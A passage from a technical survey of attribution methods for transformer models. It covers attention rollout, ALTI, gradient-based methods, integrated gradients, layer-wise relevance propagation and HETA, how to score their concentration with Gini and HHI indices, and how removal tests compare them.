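| First | 0.70 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Second | 0.20 | (1.1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Current | 0.10 | (2, 1) | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The first token is a sink whose vector points away from the output, so its contribution is zero. The HHI of the row is 0.44 with half mixing and 0.61 with ALTI, whose score reflects the vectors the layer added. With ALTI, rollout doesn't need a fixed mixing weight, because the current token's contribution includes the strength of the residual connection.

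In removal tests on BERT-type models, ALTI was much more faithful than plain rollout. Ferrando and colleagues note that ALTI stops at the last layer's vectors and doesn't include the classifier that turns them into a prediction. ALTI therefore gives the same weights whichever answer is being explained. Weighting the attention matrices by gradients is one way to make rollout specific to an answer.

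The experiments by Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that accounting for value vectors would not be enough without the right residual strength. For the models with rotary encoding, they built their matrices from ALTI-style contributions without the residual connection, then added it back using each of the three mixing rules. With half mixing, those models still had distances of 0.57 to 0.60 on educational web pages.

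### When a rollout score reflects the prompt

The prompt affects a rollout score most clearly in a shallow encoder. No token is restricted to attending to itself, so uniform attention gives almost uniform rollout weights, apart from a small surplus on the output position's own token. A high HHI must then come from the attention weights. In deep encoders, however, half mixing makes the rows of the product increasingly alike, so the score for one position depends little on which position it is.

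In a deep decoder with half mixing, the score mostly reflects depth and the mask. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token receives 0.708 of the attention weight on average in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. If every row after the first assigned it exactly that weight, half mixing would leave less than a millionth of the rollout weight on all other tokens combined. Real rows vary, but for most prompts the other tokens would still have almost no weight for the score to measure. With an illustrative mixing weight of 0.05, about 32% would remain on the other tokens.

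The three-token example shows how half mixing can hide a difference between prompts. In the table, the last token either attends evenly to all three tokens or gives 0.8 of its weight to the second token and 0.1 each to the first token and itself. The first two tokens have the same rows as before, and the model has 24 layers.

| Mixing weight | Last token's attention | Rollout weights | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
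| 0.5 | Even | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | Mostly on the second token | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | Even | 0.607, 0.202, 0.191 | 0.446 |
| 0.1 | Mostly on the second token | 0.520, 0.376, 0.104 | 0.423 |

With a mixing weight of 0.5, the two prompts give the same results to three decimal places. With a weight of 0.1, the second token's share nearly doubles, so the rollout weights do reflect the prompt. The HHI hardly changes, because the second token gains weight from both the largest and the smallest share.

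Recomputing the score with uniform attention gives a useful baseline, provided the mask, number of layers, text length and mixing weights stay the same. For a model with ALiBi, the baseline should also keep the distance penalty. Any difference from this baseline must come from the attention pattern, although a fixed feature such as an attention sink would contribute to it on every prompt. Comparing prompts of the same length in the same model helps to separate such features from the effects of a particular prompt. In the last row of the table, the HHI is 0.423 and the baseline is 0.446, so a reader could not tell from the score alone that the last token attended mostly to one word.

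## Gradient-based attribution: the methods and how to score their concentration

Rollout gives the same weights whether someone asks why a model answered "Paris" or why it didn't answer "London". Gradient-based attribution starts from one chosen output, such as the model's score for "Paris", and uses derivatives to estimate how much each input token contributed to it. The derivatives depend on every component between the input and that output, including the value vectors and feedforward networks that attention weights leave out. But many of these methods give some tokens negative scores, and the scores rarely add up to 1. Researchers have to convert them before computing a Gini coefficient or an HHI, and the conversion can change which of two prompts has the more concentrated attribution.

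### Gradients and input times gradient

Before the first layer, each token j has an embedding e_j, the vector that represents it at the input. If f is the chosen output, the two simplest scores are

$$g_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j} \right\rVert, \qquad s_j = e_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j}$$

The gradient norm g_j measures how fast the output changes when the embedding moves slightly in the direction that changes the output fastest. Input times gradient, s_j, estimates how much the output would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes linearly. Each method needs one forward and one backward pass.

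Take three tokens whose embeddings are single numbers, 2, 0.4 and 5, and the function

$$f(x) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$$

The output is 1.7. Setting each token to zero in turn lowers it by 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5, so the first token matters most. But its gradient is zero because min(x₁, 1) is flat once x₁ exceeds 1, so its value is zero under both scores. This is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used the same flat function to show that gradients violate a requirement they call sensitivity, which is that a feature should get a non-zero score if changing it alone changes the output.

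*XAI for Transformers* (2022) argues that attention heads and layer normalization cause much of the unreliability of gradients in transformers. Normalization divides a vector by its overall size, so doubling the vector doesn't change the result. Suppose a token's vector is (3, 4) and the output is the first number divided by the root mean square of both. Input times gradient gives the first number a score of +0.54 and the second −0.54, so the token's total score is zero even though the output is 0.85. In a full transformer, the residual connections usually keep the total from being exactly zero, but large positive and negative scores can still cancel.

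### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input e′, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input e:

$$\text{IG}_j = (e_j - e'_j) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_j}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, x₁ goes from 0 to 2. Its gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The table compares the methods, with the HHI calculated after rescaling each row to sum to 1.

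| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.722 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.592 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.446 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.592 |

The first three rows each rank a different token highest. Saturation also removes one token from the count, so the output appears to depend on fewer tokens than it does.

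Integrated gradients always add up to f(e) − f(e′), the change in output between the baseline and the input. This property is called completeness, and according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. The scores add up to the full output of 1.7 with the zero baseline, but to 0.7 with the other baseline, because the output at that baseline already includes the first token's whole effect.

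The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding, although no real word has that embedding. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the natural limit for an unimportant word. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives, including the average input, a random training example and a paraphrase of the sentence.

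Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the whole output to x₁, because it is the smaller input all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs can be switched on, gives half to each. The HHI is therefore 1 with integrated gradients and 0.5 with Shapley–Shubik. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these two answers "somewhat subjective".

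A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Explaining one output can therefore take hundreds of backward passes.

### Gradient-weighted attention

Another approach keeps the attention weights and uses gradients to correct them. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the output y with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over heads:

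$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^h} \odot A^h\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. R starts as the identity matrix, and the second formula updates it at every layer, beginning with the one nearest the input.

The derivative is what brings in the value vectors. A head's output at position i is the weighted sum of the value vectors, so by the chain rule

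$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i} \cdot v_j$$

A token gets a high score if it has a large attention weight and its value vector points in a direction that raises y. The derivative of y with respect to o_i also reflects the effect of all later layers, including their feedforward networks.

Suppose one head produces the output directly, with attention weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and values of 0.1, 2 and −1. The output is 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.37. The derivative with respect to each weight is the corresponding value, so multiplying each weight by its derivative gives 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10. The method replaces the negative product with 0. The first token has 70% of the attention but only 15% of the positive score.

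The update rule builds on rollout. After L layers, R equals (I + Ā_L) ⋯ (I + Ā₁), whereas rollout with half mixing multiplies matrices 0.5(I + W). The main difference is that the rows of Ā usually sum to much less than 1. If a row sums to s, attention's share of that layer's mixture is s/(1 + s). In the example, s is 0.47 and the share is 0.32. A smaller s slows the drift towards the first token in a decoder, just as a smaller mixing weight does in rollout.

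However, s depends on the units of y. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is 99% certain of its answer. The derivative of its probability is then about a hundredth of the derivative of its logit, the raw score before conversion to a probability. Using the probability as y instead of the logit lowers s from 0.47 to about 0.005. If the third token is the output position, the identity matrix adds 1 to its score. The HHI of the row is then 0.54 for the logit and 0.99 for the probability. Subtracting the identity matrix gives an HHI of 0.75 in both cases. With several layers, subtraction doesn't remove the whole effect, because paths through two layers shrink by the square of the factor for one layer.

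Chefer and colleagues recognized that these gradients tend to make the attention part small. For models that process text and images in separate streams, they rescale it so that each row adds up to 1 and counts as much as the identity. They don't do this for ordinary self-attention. They tested the method on VisualBERT, LXMERT and DETR, which process images or combine images with text, and not on any decoder-only language model.

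Dropping the negative products before averaging can also inflate a token's score. If one head gives a token +0.4 and another gives it −0.4, the token ends up with 0.2, even though the two effects cancel. Storing every attention matrix already made long texts impractical to analyze, and this method doubles the memory needed because it also stores each matrix's derivative.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

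Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the value of the output and divides it among the numbers that produced it, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. For a linear layer in which output z_j is the sum of terms w_ji x_i, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If z = 3 is the sum of 5 and −2, and has a relevance of 6, the two inputs get 10 and −4. The total stays at 6, but the individual scores grow whenever positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

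Standard rules don't suit several parts of a transformer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations skipped the feedforward networks altogether. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a rule for each part:

- A nonlinear function applied to one number at a time passes its relevance on unchanged.
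- Normalization does the same. For the vector (3, 4), the first number keeps the full 0.85, so the cancellation disappears.
- A product of an attention weight and a value gives half its relevance to each.
- For softmax, if x_i is a token's score before softmax and a_i its attention weight, the score gets $R_i = x_i\big(R^{a}_i - a_i \sum_j R^{a}_j\big)$, where R^a is the relevance of the attention weights.

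The halving prevents double counting. Input times gradient would give the full 0.40 to both the second token's attention weight and its value, 0.80 in all. Applied to the earlier head, with scores before softmax of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, these rules give:

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Gradient-weighted attention | AttnLRP, through the value | AttnLRP, through the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
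| First | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.035 | −0.18 |
| Second | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.10 | −1 | 0 | −0.050 | 0.00 |

The first token gets negative relevance through its score because it takes attention away from the second token, whose value is much larger. Gradient-weighted attention can't capture this effect because it treats each weight as if it could change without affecting the others.

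These scores don't add up to the output of 0.37 because the softmax rule assigns part of the relevance to a constant term, which belongs to no token. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved, and warn that most ways of reassigning it to the inputs can make the calculation unstable.

The softmax rule also depends on details that don't affect the model's behavior. Adding 1 to all three scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the relevance through the scores becomes −0.28, 0.28 and −0.07. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that LRP can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Ordinary and integrated gradients always give the same results for such networks. A difference in concentration between two models' LRP scores may therefore come from how their developers implemented the layers.

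Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore position encodings, so they lose the relevance that belongs to a token's position rather than its content.

AttnLRP covers the whole network with about as much computation as one backward pass, while removing tokens one at a time takes a forward pass for each token. The backward pass needs the intermediate values of every layer, but a program can save memory by storing only some of them and recomputing the rest. Achtibat and colleagues list the memory needed as the square root of the number of layers in their comparison table, but describe the growth as logarithmic in their text. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the computation graph that software already builds for calculating gradients.

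### Recent methods for decoder models

Rahimi and colleagues used layer conductance, which applies the idea of integrated gradients inside the network. As the input moves from a zero baseline to the actual text, the hidden vector h at position s in a given layer also changes. The method multiplies each change by its effect on the next-token logit and adds up the results over the D numbers in that vector:

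$$C(s) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{s,d}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

They chose conductance over rollout because rollout doesn't measure how much each position contributes to the final prediction. Conductance does, but for positions in a layer rather than the original tokens.

HETA, by contrast, includes rollout in its formula. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed it for decoder models and combine three quantities for each token i:

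$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma D_i)$$

The gate M_i is the token's rollout weight multiplied by the length of its transformed value vector, added over heads and layers and rescaled so that all tokens' gates sum to 1. S_i measures curvature, using the second derivatives of the target token's log-probability. D_i is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. By default, β and γ are both 0.5, so a token with a gate of 0.3, a curvature of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.2 scores 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.09.

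The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) would have over 4 trillion entries for 512 tokens with 4,096-dimensional embeddings. HETA estimates S_i from products of the Hessian and random vectors, which can be computed without building the full matrix.

Pramanik and colleagues justify the curvature term by showing that a prediction from the gradient alone has an error of exactly ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change in the embeddings and H is the Hessian at some point along that change. In their example, gradients and integrated gradients are both zero because the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) is flat between the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (0, 0), yet raising x₁ to 2.1 would increase the output to 0.1.

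This example is weak support for HETA, because the second derivatives are zero there too. The output is 0 at both ends of the path, so there is no change for integrated gradients to attribute. The estimate of S_i in the paper's main text uses only second derivatives within one token's own embedding, so it would be zero for the function x₁x₂, where each token's effect depends entirely on the other.

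The gate can also carry over rollout's bias towards the first token, although the value vectors reduce it. If that token has 0.85 of the rollout weight, as in the earlier 1,000-token example, and its value vector is a tenth as long as the others, its gate is still about 0.36.

HETA is slow and uses a lot of memory. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scoring 1,000 examples took 455 seconds and up to 53 GB. Approximating the Hessian and splitting texts into windows of 512 tokens reduced this to 245 seconds and 32 GB.

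Pramanik and colleagues also measured whether attribution falls in the right part of a text. They joined a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question, then subtracted the story's share of the attribution from the share on the relevant words of the science passage. Since all shares add up to 1, the difference can't exceed 1. But the paper reports 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J, so readers can't interpret its values as differences between shares.

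Chefer and colleagues' method also builds on rollout. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) runs LRP through selected attention heads and then combines the layers by rollout. Integrated gradients, conductance and AttnLRP don't use rollout.

Signed scores can also come from methods that use neither gradients nor attention, such as the one in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026). It scores a token by dividing the probability of a response given the full prompt by the response's probability when that token could be anything in the vocabulary, then taking the logarithm. A token that raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30 scores 1.10, and one that lowers it from 0.60 to 0.30 scores −0.69.

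### From signed scores to a Gini coefficient or an HHI

The usual formulas for HHI and the Gini coefficient don't work on signed scores. Suppose a model rates a film review as positive, and four words have scores of 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each score by their total, 0.3, gives "shares" of 3.00, −2.67, 0.33 and 0.33. The HHI is then 16.3 and the Gini coefficient is 4.25, although neither should exceed 1.

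Three common remedies are taking absolute values, setting negative scores to zero, and squaring every score. In the table, review A has the scores above and review B has scores of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Conversion | Gini, A | HHI, A | Gini, B | HHI, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.432 | 0.455 |
| Positive scores only | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.432 | 0.455 |
| Squares | 0.515 | 0.493 | 0.668 | 0.800 |

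B is more concentrated than A on both indices when we use absolute values or squares. A is more concentrated when we keep only the positive scores, because A has one word with a strong positive score and one with a strong negative score, and the negative one is removed.

Absolute values are suitable for measuring how many words affected the output in either direction, and positive scores for measuring how many supported it. The zeros that replace negative scores should stay in the row, because deleting the negative word instead would lower A's Gini coefficient from 0.614 to 0.485. Squaring is harder to justify because it exaggerates differences between large and small scores before the index is applied, and the HHI then squares them again.

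Taking absolute values hides how much the positive and negative scores cancel. The size of the signed total divided by the sum of the absolute values measures this cancellation, and is 0.16 for A and 1 for B. Reporting this ratio with the concentration score would distinguish cases with strong evidence both for and against the model's answer from cases with little evidence against it.

The same problem arises inside each token, because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and each has its own signed score. The table shows three tokens with two dimensions each.

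| Token | Scores by dimension | Sum, then absolute value | Absolute values, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| HHI | | 0.440 | 0.538 |
| Gini | | 0.267 | 0.410 |

The order of the two steps changes the top token as well as both indices. Rahimi and colleagues sum signed scores over the hidden dimensions and then rescale the totals to sum to 1, whereas *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* takes absolute values first. For integrated gradients, summing the signed scores first is the more natural choice, because the tokens' scores then still account for the change in output.

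### How noise makes attribution look more even

In deep networks, gradients can change erratically between nearly identical inputs. This noise adds to every token's score, which tends to lower concentration just as mixing a row with uniform weights does.

For example, a prompt might have 100 tokens, only one of which affects the output. That token has a true score of 1, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and the other tokens have true scores of zero. Every dimension of every token also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1/4,096, equal to the influential token's true score per dimension.

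| Scores | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.99 | 1 |
| Noisy, summed before taking absolute values | about 0.66 | about 0.21 |
| Noisy, absolute values taken before summing | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

Summing the signed scores within each token before taking absolute values cancels most of the noise. The important token still stands out, but the effective number of tokens rises from 1 to about 5. Taking absolute values before summing prevents this cancellation, and the scores look almost uniform. A low HHI may therefore mean that the attribution is noisy, even if the model depends on a single token.

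How much this matters depends on the model and the method. With the basic LRP rule, Achtibat and colleagues found pronounced noise in vision transformers but no visible noise in language models, so they used a noise-reducing rule only for the vision models. They found that input times gradient was noisy in language models, however. Averaging over repeated inputs doesn't necessarily help. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to a forecasting model and takes the absolute value for each input before averaging, so random errors with opposite signs don't cancel.

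### Using the Gini coefficient to weight attention heads

GradSkip, the method for vision transformers in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation*, combines the Gini-based head weights described earlier with a gradient term. Attention head q in a layer gets the weight

$$\omega_q = \alpha\,\tilde g_q + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{G_q}{\sum_r G_r}$$

where G_q is the head's Gini coefficient. The other term, g̃_q, is high for heads that attend to image patches where the output has large gradients, and is zero for heads below a threshold. The setting α controls the balance between the two.

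On its own, the Gini term changes the weights only moderately. Two heads with coefficients of 0.9 and 0.6 would get 60% and 40% of the weight, so even a rather diffuse head keeps a large share. The gradient term can remove heads, but it uses the gradient of the layer's whole output, so two heads with identical attention patterns get identical weights even if one has value vectors of zero and contributes nothing.

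GradSkip then carries relevance back through the weighted attention matrices, much as rollout does. In each layer, it estimates how much relevance should follow the residual connection by comparing the layer's output with its input, after multiplying both by the gradient. Under the paper's definition of this comparison, a layer that leaves its input unchanged still assigns half the relevance to attention, as half mixing does.

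The researchers tested GradSkip on everyday photographs and images of blood cells. They report state-of-the-art faithfulness with over 14 times less computation than the best existing methods. Combining the gradient and Gini terms gave better explanations than using either alone. This supports using head concentration alongside gradients in these image models, though GradSkip's explanations also depend on how it treats residual connections.

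### The Gini coefficient of saliency maps under pruning

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, calculated the Gini coefficient directly on attribution scores. They studied ResNet-18, an image classifier that has no attention heads. They scored every pixel by plain gradients and by integrated gradients, and took absolute values before computing the coefficient.

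The researchers removed between 10% and 70% of the network's smallest parameters and retrained what remained. Accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%, but the saliency maps became more concentrated. The Gini coefficient peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for integrated gradients, then leveled off.

At every level of pruning, integrated gradients had a higher Gini coefficient than plain gradients. Both methods were applied to the same network, so the gap must come from the methods themselves, probably because integrated gradients multiply each score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If four pixels have equal gradients and brightness values of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the Gini coefficient is 0 for the gradients but 0.58 for integrated gradients with a black baseline. Part of the concentration may therefore come from the contrast in the image.

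Suwal and colleagues also tested the maps' faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how quickly accuracy fell. In this network, the integrated gradients maps were most concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient, at up to 20% pruning, but their faithfulness was largely unchanged there and improved most at 50 to 70% pruning.

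## Removal tests that compare rollout with gradient-based methods

In decoder models, gradient-based scores often predict the effect of removing tokens better than attention rollout does. Their advantage is large in one kind of test and disappears in others, sometimes on the same model and data. None of these tests shows that a method's scores are as concentrated as they should be.

### Soft removal in decoder models

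Two recent comparisons used soft removal, which blanks embeddings at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, instead of deleting the top-ranked tokens. Soft sufficiency measures how well the prediction survives when high-scoring tokens are more likely to be kept, and soft comprehensiveness measures how much it changes when they are more likely to be removed. Higher values are better for both.

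*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested six decoder models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were completing a factual sentence (Known), producing a word related to an earlier one despite a distracting sentence in between (LongRA), and continuing a Wikipedia biography (WikiBio). The researchers combined the two soft scores and reported the logarithm of the ratio to a random baseline, so zero means no better than random. The table gives averages over the six models.

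| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Rollout | −0.03 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Input times gradient | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Hiding parts of the input in turn | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Input times gradient beat rollout in all 18 combinations of model and task, and integrated gradients did so in 16. One of the 18 may be a duplicate, because eight of the ten methods have identical LongRA scores for the two Gemma models in the paper. Noiser, the researchers' own method, adds a small amount of noise to one token's embedding at a time and records the drop in the answer's probability. The test also disturbs embeddings, which makes Noiser's large lead less surprising.

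Pramanik and colleagues ran soft tests on GPT-J, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B, using LongRA, WikiBio and a set of questions about stories. Integrated gradients scored higher than rollout in 20 of 24 comparisons, and all four exceptions were on WikiBio. The direction of the difference agrees with the Noiser results, but the exact values are hard to trust because some of them repeat. For the Llama model, rollout has a soft comprehensiveness of −1.48 on all three datasets, and integrated gradients has 0.13 on all three. Four other methods have identical rows of results for Phi-3 and Qwen2.5.

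Neither comparison included AttnLRP. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, applied layer-wise relevance propagation to Pythia and Gemma decoders that read a cell as a list of gene names. The scores picked out known marker genes far better than chance, but agreement with biology is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The highest scores also fell on the earliest genes in the list. Because the list runs from the most to the least active gene, the researchers could not tell whether the models favored informative genes or early positions.

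### Hard deletion changes the order

Pramanik and colleagues also ran ordinary deletion and insertion tests with GPT-J on LongRA. The gap between the two methods closed:

| Test (higher is better) | Integrated gradients | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Soft comprehensiveness | 1.87 | 0.41 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| Deletion | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The differences in the last two rows are within the variation between runs, so the methods tied.

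Rollout even outperformed plain gradients in an intervention on the model's internal values. Pramanik and colleagues replaced the contributions of highly ranked tokens with those from a reference run and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The rank correlation with these effects was 0.49 for rollout and 0.41 for plain gradients in GPT-J, and 0.47 and 0.40 in the Llama model. However, plain gradients are a weaker baseline than integrated gradients. When the researchers moved value vectors from a text containing the evidence into a distracting one, integrated gradients ranked an evidence token among the top five in 52% of cases, compared with 41% for rollout.

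Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, left out rollout but included attention from the last layer, which had done about as badly as rollout in the Noiser comparison. They deleted tokens in steps of 5%, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how readily the model's answer flipped. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher is better:

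| Method | IMDb | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Input times gradient | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |

Attention did better than the gradient methods on both sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST-2) but worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text. The same was true for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Integrated gradients did slightly worse than random on the film reviews in the Llama model, but Huang and Chan approximated the integral with only 16 points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300, so a finer approximation might have done better.

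### How concentration leaks into soft tests

Soft tests use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Huang and Chan found that if the test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, a method with larger scores keeps more of the text. This flaw may make soft tests less suitable for validating a Gini coefficient or an HHI than their use of score sizes suggests.

On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients and 17 for attention. Random scores also had a higher soft sufficiency (0.132) than integrated gradients (0.089) or attention (0.052), because the model received over four times as many words.

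The number of words kept is itself related to concentration. Suppose a program rescales a method's scores so that the largest equals 1. If the original shares are a₁ to aₙ, the expected number of tokens kept is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i}{a_{\max}} = \frac{1}{a_{\max}}$$

The ten-weight row from the earlier sections would keep 1/0.70 = 1.4 tokens on average, and a uniform row would keep all ten. Rollout weights with 0.85 on the first token would keep an average of 1.2 tokens, however long the prompt. If the two soft comparisons rescaled scores in this way, part of rollout's poor result came from its concentration alone, regardless of how well it ranked the other tokens.

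Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same average share of the text. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results. The table gives the means over Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and five datasets:

| Method | Corrected soft sufficiency | Corrected soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.48 | 0.64 |
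| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Input times gradient | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Attention and the gradient methods now score almost the same on sufficiency. The gradient methods' lead on comprehensiveness comes entirely from one model's results on BoolQ, and without those results attention is slightly ahead. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, attention beat both gradient methods on both measures, and the gradient methods scored just below random on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan did not test rollout, so these results don't support it, but they make the large margins in the earlier soft tests harder to interpret.

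### The faithfulness violation test

Most removal tests check whether a token matters, without checking whether it helps or hurts the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for the second question. They took the token x* with the largest score in absolute value, removed it, and compared the sign of its score w with the change in the model's confidence:

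$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \setminus x^*), \qquad \text{violation if } w(x^*)\,\Delta C < 0$$

One of their examples is a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which a model classified as negative. The two phrases pushed the prediction in opposite directions, but attention weights are never negative, so they can't show which way each phrase pushed. If "good" has the largest weight, a reader may think the word contributed to the negative classification, when removing it would make the model more confident in that classification.

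For transformers, Liu and colleagues tested VisualBERT and LXMERT, which answer questions about images. The results therefore don't come from text-only or decoder models.

| Method | Violations | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8% | 0.028 |
| Raw attention | 45.4% | 0.136 |
| Rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.9% | 0.120 |
| Input times gradient | 50.1% | 0.090 |
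| Gradient-weighted attention | 21.2% | 0.318 |

Raw attention identified tokens that mattered, with a comprehensiveness almost five times that of random scores, but it got the direction of their effect wrong nearly as often as random scores did. Using signed scores did not in itself solve this problem, since input times gradient, which is signed, did worst of all. The method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines attention with gradients, clearly did best.

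Signed methods did much better in simpler recurrent and convolutional networks, where the violation rate was 9.5% for integrated gradients, 12.1% for input times gradient and 30.9% for raw attention. Adding layers to these networks generally raised the rate. Liu and colleagues also tested the gradient's sign and size separately to see which helped. On Yelp reviews, multiplying raw attention by the full gradient cut the violation rate from 31% to 2%, while using only the gradient's sign or only its size cut it to about 15%.

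The test is coarse because it uses one token per input and gives a tiny effect in the wrong direction the same weight as a large one.

If a token's score has the wrong sign, an HHI over absolute values doesn't change, but an HHI over positive scores only will wrongly include or exclude that token.

### Results from image models

Rollout has done much better in some image models. Image models usually have no causal mask, so rollout doesn't shift weight towards the first position as it does in a decoder.

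Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained ViT-Tiny, a small 12-layer vision transformer, to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. They compared rollout with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that weights a layer's feature maps by their average gradient for the chosen class, adds them up and keeps the positive values. They set pixels to zero in order of importance and averaged the predicted class's probability along the way. This average is the deletion score, and lower is better. Rollout scored 0.22, random order 0.48 and Grad-CAM 0.49.

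This is weak evidence against gradient-based methods in general. Grad-CAM needs feature maps with a spatial layout, like those in convolutional networks. ViT-Tiny lacks them, and Grad-CAM's map for it was blank in one of the paper's examples. The audit didn't include integrated gradients or input times gradient. RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and doesn't use the model's internal values, scored 0.09, far better than rollout.

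Rollout ranked first among four model-method pairings when Jia and colleagues replaced the chosen pixels with zeros. When they blurred the pixels instead, its score rose to 0.69 and it fell to third. The researchers suggest that blurring a small defect leaves traces of it, so even a map that locates the defect exactly scores badly.

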